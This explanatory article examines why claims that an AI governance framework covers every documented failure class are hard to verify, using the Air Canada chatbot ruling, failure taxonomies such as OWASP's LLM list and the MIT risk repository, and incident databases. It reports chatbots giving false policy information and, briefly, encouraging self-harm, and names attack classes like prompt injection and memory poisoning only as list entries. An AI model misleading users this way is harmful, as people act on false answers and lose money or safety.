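# Why claims that a governance framework covers all documented AI failure classes are hard to verify

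## What a claim of complete coverage says

An AI governance framework is a set of rules, controls or duties for managing the risks of AI systems. It may be a law, a technical standard, a company policy or a software toolkit. Many frameworks start from a list of the ways AI systems go wrong, and some authors claim that theirs deals with every kind of AI failure on record. This coverage claim is hard to verify because it combines several statements that need different evidence, and for some of them hardly any evidence exists.

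### One failure, from the inside

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site wrongly said that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the actual policy, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the refund, but the airline refused. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

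People who work on AI governance would call this an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the term for any event, situation or chain of events in which an AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. The harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so losing a few hundred dollars is enough. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. The chatbot's wrong answer was a hazard until a customer acted on it. The OECD treats near misses as hazards,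 but some other bodies treat them as incidents.

A failure class is a category of failures treated as the same kind, and a taxonomy is an organised set of such classes with definitions. Several groups have classified the Air Canada case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lists it as *Incident 639*, with the machine-assigned label "false or misleading information". In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, Stanley and Lettie (2024) classified it as a case where a user acts on false information about a policy. The software-security group OWASP uses it as an example of misinformation in its list of ten risks for applications built on large language models.

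A control is a specific measure for preventing, detecting or limiting a failure. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* lists several for this class, including drawing answers from a verified database, checking key outputs automatically, having people review sensitive ones, and encouraging users to compare answers with trusted outside sources.

Three separate schemes have a class for this case, and at least one of them attaches controls to it, so it should count as covered if any failure does.

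### The wording of the claim

A claim that a framework "covers all documented AI failure classes" needs a fixed set for "all" to refer to. Stanley and Lettie built such a set by searching the AI Incident Database for "chatbot" or "LLM" (large language model). They got 135 incidents and kept the 52 in which a system's conversational output had led, or could have led, to a bad outcome. They excluded cases that concerned only account security or how a company obtained its training data. Their report lists the 52, so a reader can check a statement about all of them in an afternoon or two. Nobody has a comparable list of all AI failures or knows how long it would be.

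A claim about "documented" failures needs a named record and a date. The AI Incident Database dates the Air Canada incident to November 2022, when Moffatt used the chatbot, although the news reports it lists began in 2024. The entry in the OECD's automated monitor, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), dates from the month of the ruling. A claim about "all incidents up to the end of 2023" would therefore include the case under the first record and exclude it under the second. An author who made the claim in December 2023 could not have found the case in either record, though it was by then a year old. A record also holds only what somebody published. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), an analysis of 1,123 cases from the AI Incident Database, describes its sample as publicly visible failures and "not as a complete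 census" of harms from deployed systems.

A claim of complete coverage needs failure classes with stable boundaries, but even a simple case can be hard to classify. Stanley and Lettie's ten categories include performative utterances, in which a chatbot makes a deal or commitment that its owner did not intend. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could get a refund. One could defend classifying this as a performative utterance or as a different failure, such as false information. The choice matters if a framework controls one class well and the other poorly.

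It is also unclear whether the case belongs in an AI taxonomy. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. The tribunal heard no evidence on the point. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the ruling by the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to pre-written replies, in which case the fault could have been an out-of-date script. If so, OWASP's example does not belong on a list about language models. The fix would have been to update the script, and two of OWASP's remedies, fine-tuning the model and giving it better documents to retrieve, would not have applied.

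Boundaries also shift as the technology changes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a taxonomy organised by technical method and designed before the transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A class like this, for cases that fit nowhere else, is called a residual category.

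"Covers" is the loosest word of the four. It can mean that the framework names the class, that it assigns a control to the class, or that the control prevents the harm. OWASP's entry does the first two, but the Air Canada case shows that naming a control does not guarantee that it prevents the harm. The airline's chatbot had something close to one of OWASP's controls, since its reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt still lost money, and the tribunal noted that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This was a weak form of one of the eight controls on OWASP's list, so the case does not discredit the rest.

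### Three links, two measures

A claim that a framework covers a body of incidents in the full sense depends on three links:

1. **Incident to class.** Each recorded incident fits a class on the framework's list.
2. **Class to control.** Each class has at least one control mapped to it.
3. **Control to effect.** The control, if in place, would have prevented, detected or limited the incident.

Asking people to sort incident reports into the framework's classes can test the link from incident to class. Checking the link from class to control requires only the framework's own text. Checking the link from control to effect requires knowing how a control behaves in a working organisation, which is much harder to find out. Stanley and Lettie compare controls to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that several together lower the chance of harm without removing it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026),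 in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review, a common control, can formally remain in place while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine. Their paper is a synthesis with no new measurements, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

In New York City, officials' awareness of a failure class and a well-known example of it did not prevent a similar failure. According to Stanley and Lettie, a city official cited the Air Canada case as the kind of incident that would be unacceptable in a government service. But the city's MyCity chatbot gave answers that conflicted with city policy on basic topics, some of which could have led users to break the law. The city then added a disclaimer and described the launch as a period of testing.

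Two measures follow from the links. Structural coverage looks only at the list:

$$\text{structural coverage} = \frac{\text{classes with at least one mapped control}}{\text{classes on the list}}$$

Empirical coverage looks at what happened:

$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{\text{incidents that fit a class and whose mapped control would have worked}}{\text{all recorded incidents}}$$

Here, a control "worked" if it prevented, detected or limited the failure. Suppose a framework has controls for eleven of its twelve failure classes, and somebody checks it against a record of 200 incidents.

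| Stage | Incidents remaining | Share of the stage before | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 200 | – | 100% |
| Fit one of the twelve classes | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| Fall in a class with a control | 171 | 90% | 85.5% |
| Control would have worked | 100 | 58% | 50% |

The framework's structural coverage is 92% (11 out of 12), but its empirical coverage is only 50%. An author could truthfully claim that 95% of incidents fit the taxonomy, or that 90% of classified incidents have a control, and a hurried reader would mistake either figure for empirical coverage.

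Now suppose the author notices the twelfth class, which holds the 19 incidents without a control, and maps a yearly staff training course to it. Every class now has a control, so structural coverage is 100%. Empirical coverage stays at 50% if the course would have stopped none of the 19 incidents, and rises only to 59.5% if it would have stopped all of them. The two measures also differ because structural coverage gives every class the same weight, whether it holds one incident or eighty.

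The figure of 100 in the bottom row is the least certain in the table, because it depends on a judgement about something that did not happen and on what counts as a control working. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative conceded in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. If the control is "staff investigate complaints and correct the chatbot", it detected this failure, but only after Moffatt had paid full fare, and it produced no refund. An assessor would score the incident as covered if detection were enough, but not if the control also had to keep the customer from losing money. A published figure for empirical coverage means little unless the scoring rule is published with it.

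### Why one misfit counts for more than a hundred fits

A claim of complete coverage is a universal statement. In its weakest sense, it says that no documented failure lies outside the framework's classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the principle on which Popper built his theory of science: no amount of experience can verify a universal proposition, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. A coverage claim could therefore still be false after a hundred incidents that fit the framework, while one that does not fit would refute it.

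Checking cases cannot verify a universal claim about a set with no known end. If the set is short and closed, somebody can check every member and verify the claim. "Each of the 52 incidents in this appendix fits one of our ten categories" can be checked this way. "Our categories cover all documented AI failures" usually cannot, because it doesn't specify a record or a date, and more failures are documented while the reader is checking.

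A counterexample refutes the claim only if the authors cannot change the terms once it turns up. If a framework has no class for scripted chatbots that give out-of-date answers, a critic could cite the Air Canada case. The authors could reply that the chatbot was not really AI, stretch "misinformation" to include stale scripts, or point to a class called "other". The mathematical philosopher Imre Lakatos called this general habit monster-barring, which Weisstein, in *Monster-Barring*, describes as refining a hypothesis to rule out nasty counterexamples. Popper's remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A framework would therefore need written class definitions, a rule for what counts as an AI system, and a statement that any incident placed in "other" counts as a miss. A taxonomy that treats "other" as an ordinary class can fit any incident, so its perfect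 fit is no evidence that its remaining classes cover the documented failures.

Adding a class after an incident fails to fit a framework is not dishonest, and it probably improves the framework. But the claim that the revised framework covers all documented failure classes is new, and the incident that prompted the change cannot be used to test it.

In practice, a single awkward case does not always refute a claim of complete coverage. Popper allowed that an apparent counterexample may itself be mistaken, and he compared the decision to accept one to a jury's verdict. The Air Canada chatbot is a fair example, since the evidence about its design never came out. If authors weaken the claim from "all" to "at least 90% of incidents", one misfit no longer refutes it, and a critic has to show from a suitable sample that the share is lower. The weaker claim is more reasonable but takes more work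 to test.

### Who acts on the claim

The meaning of "covers" matters because people spend money and assign blame based on how they interpret it. A buyer choosing a toolkit for a customer-service chatbot wants to know that the controls work. An auditor who reads policies and registers can confirm that a control exists for each class, but may be unable to confirm that it works.

Class boundaries matter legally to regulators. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the definition of an incident determines the obligations and liabilities of the companies involved, so a company may have no duty to report a failure that falls outside the wording. Courts may face a related question. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, asked in National Magazine whether following established standards would negate liability for negligence when an AI chatbot goes wrong. If courts ever decide that it does, a company's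 reliance on a supposedly complete framework could determine whether it is liable.

Insurers have the most direct interest in the figure at the bottom of the table. Lloyd's of London launched a product in 2025 to cover losses from AI malfunctions, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database files with the Air Canada case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. An underwriter needs to know how often failures happen, what they cost and how far a client's controls reduce them, and a mapping with a control in every row provides none of those numbers.

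## How lists of AI failure types are made and why they change

People make lists of AI failure classes in four main ways. They merge published lists, poll practitioners, sort incident reports by technical cause, or sort them by the harm done. Each method captures some kinds of failure more easily than others, and the makers usually revise their list within a year or two.

### Merging published lists

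The largest merged list is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they built it:

1. In April 2024 they searched an academic index and seven preprint servers for classifications of AI risk. They then followed citations in both directions and asked the authors they had found to name anything missing.
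2. They kept documents that proposed their own classification and applied across industries. They left out anything not in English and anything about a single sector, tool or kind of risk.
3. They copied each risk into a database in the wording of its source.
4. They took one existing taxonomy, tried to sort the risks into it, altered it where risks would not fit, and repeated this until the relevant risks had a place.

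The list began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, chosen because it was broad and among the most cited works in the collection. The categories changed considerably before the list reached its present form.

| Stage | Areas | Subdomains | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy | 6 | 20 | – |
| After 100 risks | 7 | 24 | New area for system safety; new entries for security attacks, race dynamics and governance failure |
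| After 200 risks | 7 | 22 | Two discrimination entries became one; lethal autonomous weapons lost their own entry |
| After all 777 risks | 7 | 23 | "Dangerous capabilities" split off from "AI pursuing its own goals" |
| 2025 edition | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks joined the list |

The number of subdomains is a poor measure of how much a list covers. Autonomous weapons no longer have their own entry, but the definition of the weapons subdomain still mentions them, so the list is shorter but still includes the subject.

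Which sources the team found also depended partly on luck. They used software that ranks papers by likely relevance, and it placed one of four papers they already knew to be essential several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to another ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. They could catch this error because they already knew about the paper, but they could not run the same check for papers they had never heard of.

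The current edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,506 of them (87%) into the seven domains, leaving 219 outside. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first edition, in August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks, and three later rounds added 31 more. Those rounds added roughly 950 risks but only one new subdomain. This is the best evidence that a merged list eventually settles down, though it is weaker than it looks because the coders put each risk into the single most relevant subdomain, and one as wide as "lack of capability or robustness" can absorb nearly anything. The team also found many sources through each other's citations and authors' recommendations, so the 74 documents are far from independent.

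### How much of the merged list one source covers

When the repository first came out with 23 subdomains, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that the average source framework mentioned 34% of them, or about eight. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned fewer than 20%. The broadest, a 2024 work by Gabriel and colleagues on AI assistants, mentioned 70%.

The typical source's coverage has barely changed in the current edition, where Slattery and colleagues report a median of 8 subdomains out of 24, with a range from 1 to 20. The broadest source is now a 2024 framework by Gipiškis and colleagues, which covers 83% of the subdomains. It has no entries for unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, or AI welfare. AI welfare appears in only two documents, but unequal performance was on record before the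 framework was published. Weidinger and colleagues had listed worse results for some languages and social groups as an observed risk in 2022.

A low score may simply reflect a narrow scope. A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues covers 1 of the 24 subdomains because it is only about multi-agent risks. Stanley and Lettie's chatbot taxonomy covers 6. It may describe chatbot failures well, but a company with a control for each of its ten categories would have addressed a quarter of the repository's subdomains. High scores also need care, because a framework gets credit for a subdomain if it lists one risk that belongs there, however briefly.

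### Polling practitioners

OWASP limits its list for language-model applications to ten entries. The list is meant to direct effort to the most pressing security risks, and OWASP does not present it as complete. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the project, explain how the August 2026 edition was made.

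The working group started with 20 candidates: the ten entries from the 2025 list, six new risks it was tracking, and four narrower risks that it folded into existing entries, such as attacks that use images, video or audio to get round a model's safeguards. About 29 practitioners scored each candidate for importance, and the median of their rankings set its place in the vote. The 2025 edition relied on expert consensus alone. For 2026, the group gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and a ranking based on public incident reports one-quarter, although the two rankings agree only weakly. The group ranked three entries, including data and model poisoning, by the vote alone because the incident data could not support an estimate.

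All ten published entries were already on the previous list. Voters had ranked a new candidate, persistent memory poisoning, fourth out of 20. In this attack, somebody plants false content in the memory that an AI agent carries from one session to the next. Another new candidate, attacks through the interface that connects models to outside tools, came seventh. The working group held back both, along with the four other new candidates. The incident record contained almost no cases of either, which is one reason to wait, but Lambros and Wilson themselves argue that expert opinion should count for more than incident counts when a threat is new. A framework could therefore have controls for all ten entries on the 2026 list and none for memory poisoning, which the project's own experts ranked in their top five.

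Lambros and Wilson also acknowledge that voters tend to remember what they read about recently and to anchor on the previous list. When ten of the 20 candidates come from the previous list, those classes have an advantage even if every voter judges honestly.

### Sorting incidents by cause

The two remaining methods start from past events. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies incidents in the AI Incident Database by their technical causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) built it one batch of incidents at a time, and annotators could create new labels when they needed them.

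An annotator first identifies the system's goal, which news reports nearly always include (translation, in the worked example). The annotator then looks up the technologies used in earlier incidents with the same goal and combines this with expert knowledge to infer how the new system probably worked. Finally, the annotator infers why the system failed, using earlier failures of similar systems as a guide. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to the passage in the report that supports it.

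The marks are needed because outsiders seldom know what caused an incident. In the first batch of 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were only "potential". Annotators assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 technical causes, so a claim that a framework covers the cause of an incident could refer to any of several.

Relying on earlier incidents can also spread mistakes. Suppose an annotator applied GMF to the Air Canada chatbot using only news reports. The annotator could easily label the goal "chatbot". After finding that many other chatbot incidents involved large language models, the annotator might reasonably label the technology "transformer, potential". But the chatbot may only have matched keywords to scripts, in which case the right label would be GMF's "conditional logic". The mistaken label would then be among the records the next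 annotator uses.

### Sorting incidents by harm

The AI Harm Framework avoids most of this guesswork. Hoffmann and Frase published it in 2023 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an annotator first asks whether the harm is tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage, or intangible. The annotator then decides whether the harm has already occurred or may yet occur, and puts it in a category such as harm to physical health, financial loss or a violation of human rights. An annotator can classify Jake Moffatt's case without knowing how the chatbot worked, because he had already suffered a tangible financial loss.

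A label such as "financial loss" gives little help in choosing a control, because it covers a chatbot's wrong answer about fares, a trading program's bad order and a fraudster's cloned voice, and no single measure would stop all three. Pittaras and McGregor built GMF partly because an earlier CSET taxonomy focused on what happened and its effects rather than the technical causes.

### Why one edition differs from the next

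OWASP has published three editions of its list, and the entries line up roughly as follows. The numbers are ranks.

| 2023 | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection |
| 6 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 8 Excessive Agency | 6 Excessive Agency | 3 Excessive Agency |
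| 5 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 Supply Chain | 4 Supply Chain |
| 3 Training Data Poisoning | 4 Data and Model Poisoning | 5 Data and Model Poisoning |
| 4 Model Denial of Service | 10 Unbounded Consumption | 6 Unbounded Consumption |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 Misinformation |
| – | 7 System Prompt Leakage | 8 Hidden Context Exposure |
| – | 8 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
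| 2 Insecure Output Handling | 5 Improper Output Handling | 10 Improper Output Handling |
| 7 Insecure Plugin Design | – | – |
| 10 Model Theft | – | – |

Between 2023 and 2025, two entries were removed, two were added, and several changed name or scope. Between 2025 and 2026, the ten entries stayed the same, except that one was renamed and the order changed. Changes like these have four causes.

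Some changes to these lists follow new technology. OWASP added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses to the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, after many developers had begun storing documents as strings of numbers so that a model could look up relevant passages before answering. An application without such a store cannot fail in this way, and few applications had one when the first edition came out.

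Other changes follow new uses of existing technology. Excessive Agency, giving a model more permissions or independence than its task needs, ranked eighth on the 2023 list. It rose to sixth and then to third as developers used models as agents that act on their own. The auditing firm Eticas gives agentic AI a top-level category in its taxonomy. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that the major regulations were written before agents came into use. A company could therefore have a control for every risk such a regulation names and still have none for agents.

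New evidence about a known system can also lead to a new class. Many developers assumed that users could not get at system prompts, the hidden instructions developers write for their models. The 2025 edition added System Prompt Leakage after real exploits showed that users could. A class can also be added before most of the failures it covers have occurred. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* attributes the repository's new multi-agent subdomain to recent research on how agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced one of the studies in that subdomain, acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

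The remaining changes are editorial. The repository's team split "dangerous capabilities" from "pursuing its own goals" because it had decided that what a system can do and what it tends to do are separate matters, not because AI systems had changed. When OWASP replaced Overreliance with Misinformation, it moved the failure from people who trusted a model too much to the model's output. In 2023 the Air Canada case would have belonged under Overreliance because Moffatt trusted the chatbot. By 2025 it was an example of Misinformation because the chatbot gave false information. The heading may influence which control a company chooses, perhaps a warning to users for Overreliance and a check on answers for Misinformation.

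These causes affect old coverage claims differently. Suppose an author claimed in 2023 to cover every documented failure class, and the next edition of a list added one. If the addition came from evidence that was already public in 2023, the claim was false when made. If it came from technology that nobody had yet deployed, the claim was true when made but is no longer true. If the editors split an existing class in two, the claim is as true or false as before, although a table that maps controls to the new list now has an empty row. In practice the causes overlap. The addition of System Prompt Leakage, for instance, depended on both a common way of building applications and a run of exploits. To tell these situations apart, readers need an edition history that gives the reasons for each change.

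### Exhaustive or informative

A taxonomy of AI failures can easily be exhaustive if it does not also have to be informative. For example, a single class called "AI failure" would include every case but give the reader no useful information about any of them.

The repository sorts risks into 24 subdomains and also classifies them by cause, using three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also allows the answer "other", so every risk fits. But about a fifth of the risks are classed as "other" on the first question, three in ten on the second and a quarter on the third. Even definite answers can group very different risks together. For example, "human, intentional, after deployment" describes both a student who cheats with a chatbot and a state that uses AI to design a weapon.

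Narrow classes give better guidance than broad ones. Eticas separates two ways that a model can leak personal data, which a single "privacy" class would not distinguish. The model can repeat something that a user put into the conversation, or it can reproduce something from its training data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade training-data leaks more severely because the people affected had no idea they were exposed. These leaks get the worst rating starting at a 30% extraction rate, compared with 60% for conversation leaks. The remedies also differ, since a company can keep personal data out of a conversation but cannot easily remove it from a trained model.

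Narrow classes become outdated, like the pre-transformer taxonomy that Sidhu and colleagues describe. A hypothetical list from 2015 might have had classes for decision trees, recommendation algorithms, image-recognition networks and speech recognition, plus "other", and placed 95 of every 100 incidents in a named class. A chatbot that invents a policy, a program that writes insecure code and an agent that deletes a database all run on transformers today, and none of them has a class on that list. If 80 of the next 100 incidents are of this kind, at least 80 go under "other". The list still covers 100% of incidents, but the share it classifies usefully has fallen from 95% to 20% or less.

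GMF, from 2022, shows a mild form of the same problem. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the technologies that annotators most often marked as known are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation (50), and convolutional neural networks (47). The most common goal is autonomous driving. These labels come from a period when much of the news about AI failures involved cars and face-recognition cameras. GMF is easier to update than a closed list because annotators can add labels as they go, and "transformer" already has 33 incidents under "potential".

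Continually adding and revising labels also breaks comparisons over time, a difficulty that Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. If Overreliance becomes Misinformation, nobody can tell whether the class grew between 2023 and 2025 without re-sorting the old cases. Slattery and colleagues rechecked the first 100 risks when they revised their categories, which was feasible with a few hundred short entries but is much harder with thousands of incident reports.

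Lists that classify AI failures by harm last longer than lists that classify them by cause. People lost money, health and legal rights because of faulty machines before transformers existed, and they still do. A taxonomy of harms can therefore stay exhaustive for decades, but it contains little information about causes.

### Several correct lists

Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and complain that regulators cannot readily compare audits based on different ones. Their figure comes from the MIT repository, which includes only documents that passed its filters, so the true number is higher.

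Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction, but that different taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and two MIT taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, though nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole database. The Air Canada case illustrates how one incident can be classified under several taxonomies. The database assigned its MIT hazard taxonomy label by machine, and the other labels are ones a careful reader might choose.

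| Taxonomy | Question it answers | Label for the Air Canada case |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, by cause | Who or what caused it, on purpose or not, and when? | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT, by hazard | What kind of hazard or harm is it? | False or misleading information |
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work, and why did it fail? | Chatbot; technology and cause uncertain |
| CSET | What harm occurred? | Tangible financial loss |
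| OWASP, 2025 | Which security risk of a language-model application is it? | Misinformation |

The labels do not contradict each other, except that OWASP's assumes a language model. Slattery and colleagues set out to produce a single classification, but they similarly found that broad causes, such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", did not fit in the same scheme as specific hazards, such as noisy training data, so they made two classifications.

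There are good reasons to have many taxonomies, but with many of them the phrase "all failure classes" no longer refers to one set. A framework can be complete on one list and nearly empty on another. For example, a company that promises to compensate every customer who loses money, and insures itself for the rest, offers something in many of CSET's harm categories but does nothing about distributional bias or any other technical cause in GMF. An author might instead promise to cover every combination of cause and hazard. With the repository's two taxonomies, that means 27 combinations of causes and 24 subdomains, or 648 cells, many of which would contain no cases.

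Choosing the longest list does not solve the problem either, because risk lists can include failures that have only been anticipated. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues classified ten of their 20 language-model risks as observed and ten as anticipated. The anticipated risks then included fraud and help with cyberattacks. Neither of the repository's taxonomies separates observed from anticipated risks. A framework that covers all 24 subdomains therefore includes some risks that nobody has documented as failures, and it may still miss documented failures from the medical, single-sector and non-English sources that the repository left out. Sidhu and colleagues treat the mismatch between anticipated risks and recorded incidents as an unsolved problem.

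An author can at least make a coverage claim precise by naming the taxonomy and its edition. Eticas does this with its audits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tied a test for personal data leaks to version 2.0.0 of their taxonomy. In version 3.0.0 they widened the class to sensitive information in general and renamed it. The old identifier still redirects to the new one, but the result applies only to the narrower class they tested.

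## How AI incidents get recorded and which ones do not

Naming a taxonomy and its edition establishes which classes a coverage claim refers to, but checking the claim also requires a record of failures to sort into those classes. The best-known public records are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. All three depend heavily on news reports, but they define an incident differently, so their counts differ.

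### Three collections, three definitions

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | An event in which AI leads to one of a fixed list of harms; hazards are separate | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm |
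| Who finds it | Anyone who submits a report | A news-monitoring platform | Anyone who submits a report |
| Who screens it | Human editors | Language models | Reviewers, before publication |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) |

The first two totals come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and the third comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

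Most contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) come across a news article about an AI failure and send it in, though some use keyword alerts or search with language models. An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to answer: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether harm followed or nearly followed, and whether the evidence is good enough. The system counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it.

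A report that fails the test may still enter the database as an "issue", the AIID's word for a hazard. A chatbot's false answer that nobody relies on is normally an issue, so if Jake Moffatt had followed the link and read Air Canada's real policy, there would have been no incident. Invented legal citations count when they appear in a court filing but not in a private draft. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the injury. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the editors record a near harm, but they usually do not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

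The rule about safeguards matters for coverage claims because the AIID, as a result, mostly records failures that got past a system's built-in protections and leaves out cases where those protections worked. Anyone using the database to estimate how often a control prevents harm will see the control's failures but few of its successes.

Reports of the same event share one incident record, which also includes any later lawsuit, recall or apology. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the number of reports in May 2026 at 6,173, roughly four per incident.

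At the OECD, software does most of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. It passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
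3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
4. The system compares each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether any of them belong together.

The OECD's page gives the number of incidents and hazards per day as around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. So between 97% and 99% of AI news events are not counted as incidents or hazards.

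The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. This can inflate the total considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns. The monitor lists six times as many incidents as the AIID, but that does not mean it has found six times as many events.

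AIAAIC has the widest scope. According to the OECD catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. AIAAIC describes its contents as incidents and controversies that involve AI, algorithms or automation, so the Air Canada chatbot would qualify even if it only matched keywords to scripts. Agarwal and Nene judged that three of the six 2024 entries they examined might not count as incidents elsewhere. The three entries concerned Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, OpenAI collecting YouTube videos to train a model, and journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions.

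AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, also requires that an event become public. Events that never become public therefore don't count as incidents, and a claim to cover "all incidents" is much narrower than it sounds.

### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel, a series of filters an event must pass. The Air Canada case passed them all, but a very similar case could have been filtered out at any stage.

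| Filter | How the Air Canada case passed | How a similar case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | The airline refused the refund | A chatbot wrongly says there is no discount, and the passenger pays full fare without ever finding out |
| Somebody connects it with AI | The wrong answer came from a chatbot on the website | A call-centre worker reads out the same wrong answer from an AI tool |
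| Somebody reports it | Moffatt went to a tribunal, which published its ruling | The customer gives up, or the airline quietly pays |
| A database picks up the report | English-language outlets covered the ruling | One local paper covers it, in a language that no contributor reads |
| The database accepts it | The AIID's editors treated the chatbot as an AI system and the lost money as harm | An editor decides that a scripted chatbot is not AI |

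Because the filters apply one after another, their losses compound. If each of the five let through half of the events that reached it, only about 3 in 100 events would reach the database.

Incidents can be hard to notice, even for companies that monitor their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Companies also have reasons not to disclose the incidents they notice. McGregor calls collecting data on accidents and malfunctions "politically challenging" because data that helps a company improve its product also bears on its liability. Company filings can also omit incidents.

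### Which events get through

The filters make some kinds of failure more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples of likely entries, a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, and a fatal self-driving car collision that a regulator investigates. Their example of an unlikely entry is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes. No single applicant has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

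The people who submit reports also shape the record. By May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, four named individuals had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents. Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the current editors' guide, had submitted 149. The Guardian was the most common source of reports, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. In the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of incidents were in the United States and 2.3% in India. The AIID still relies on a small group of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had made 84% of its submissions by mid-2026.

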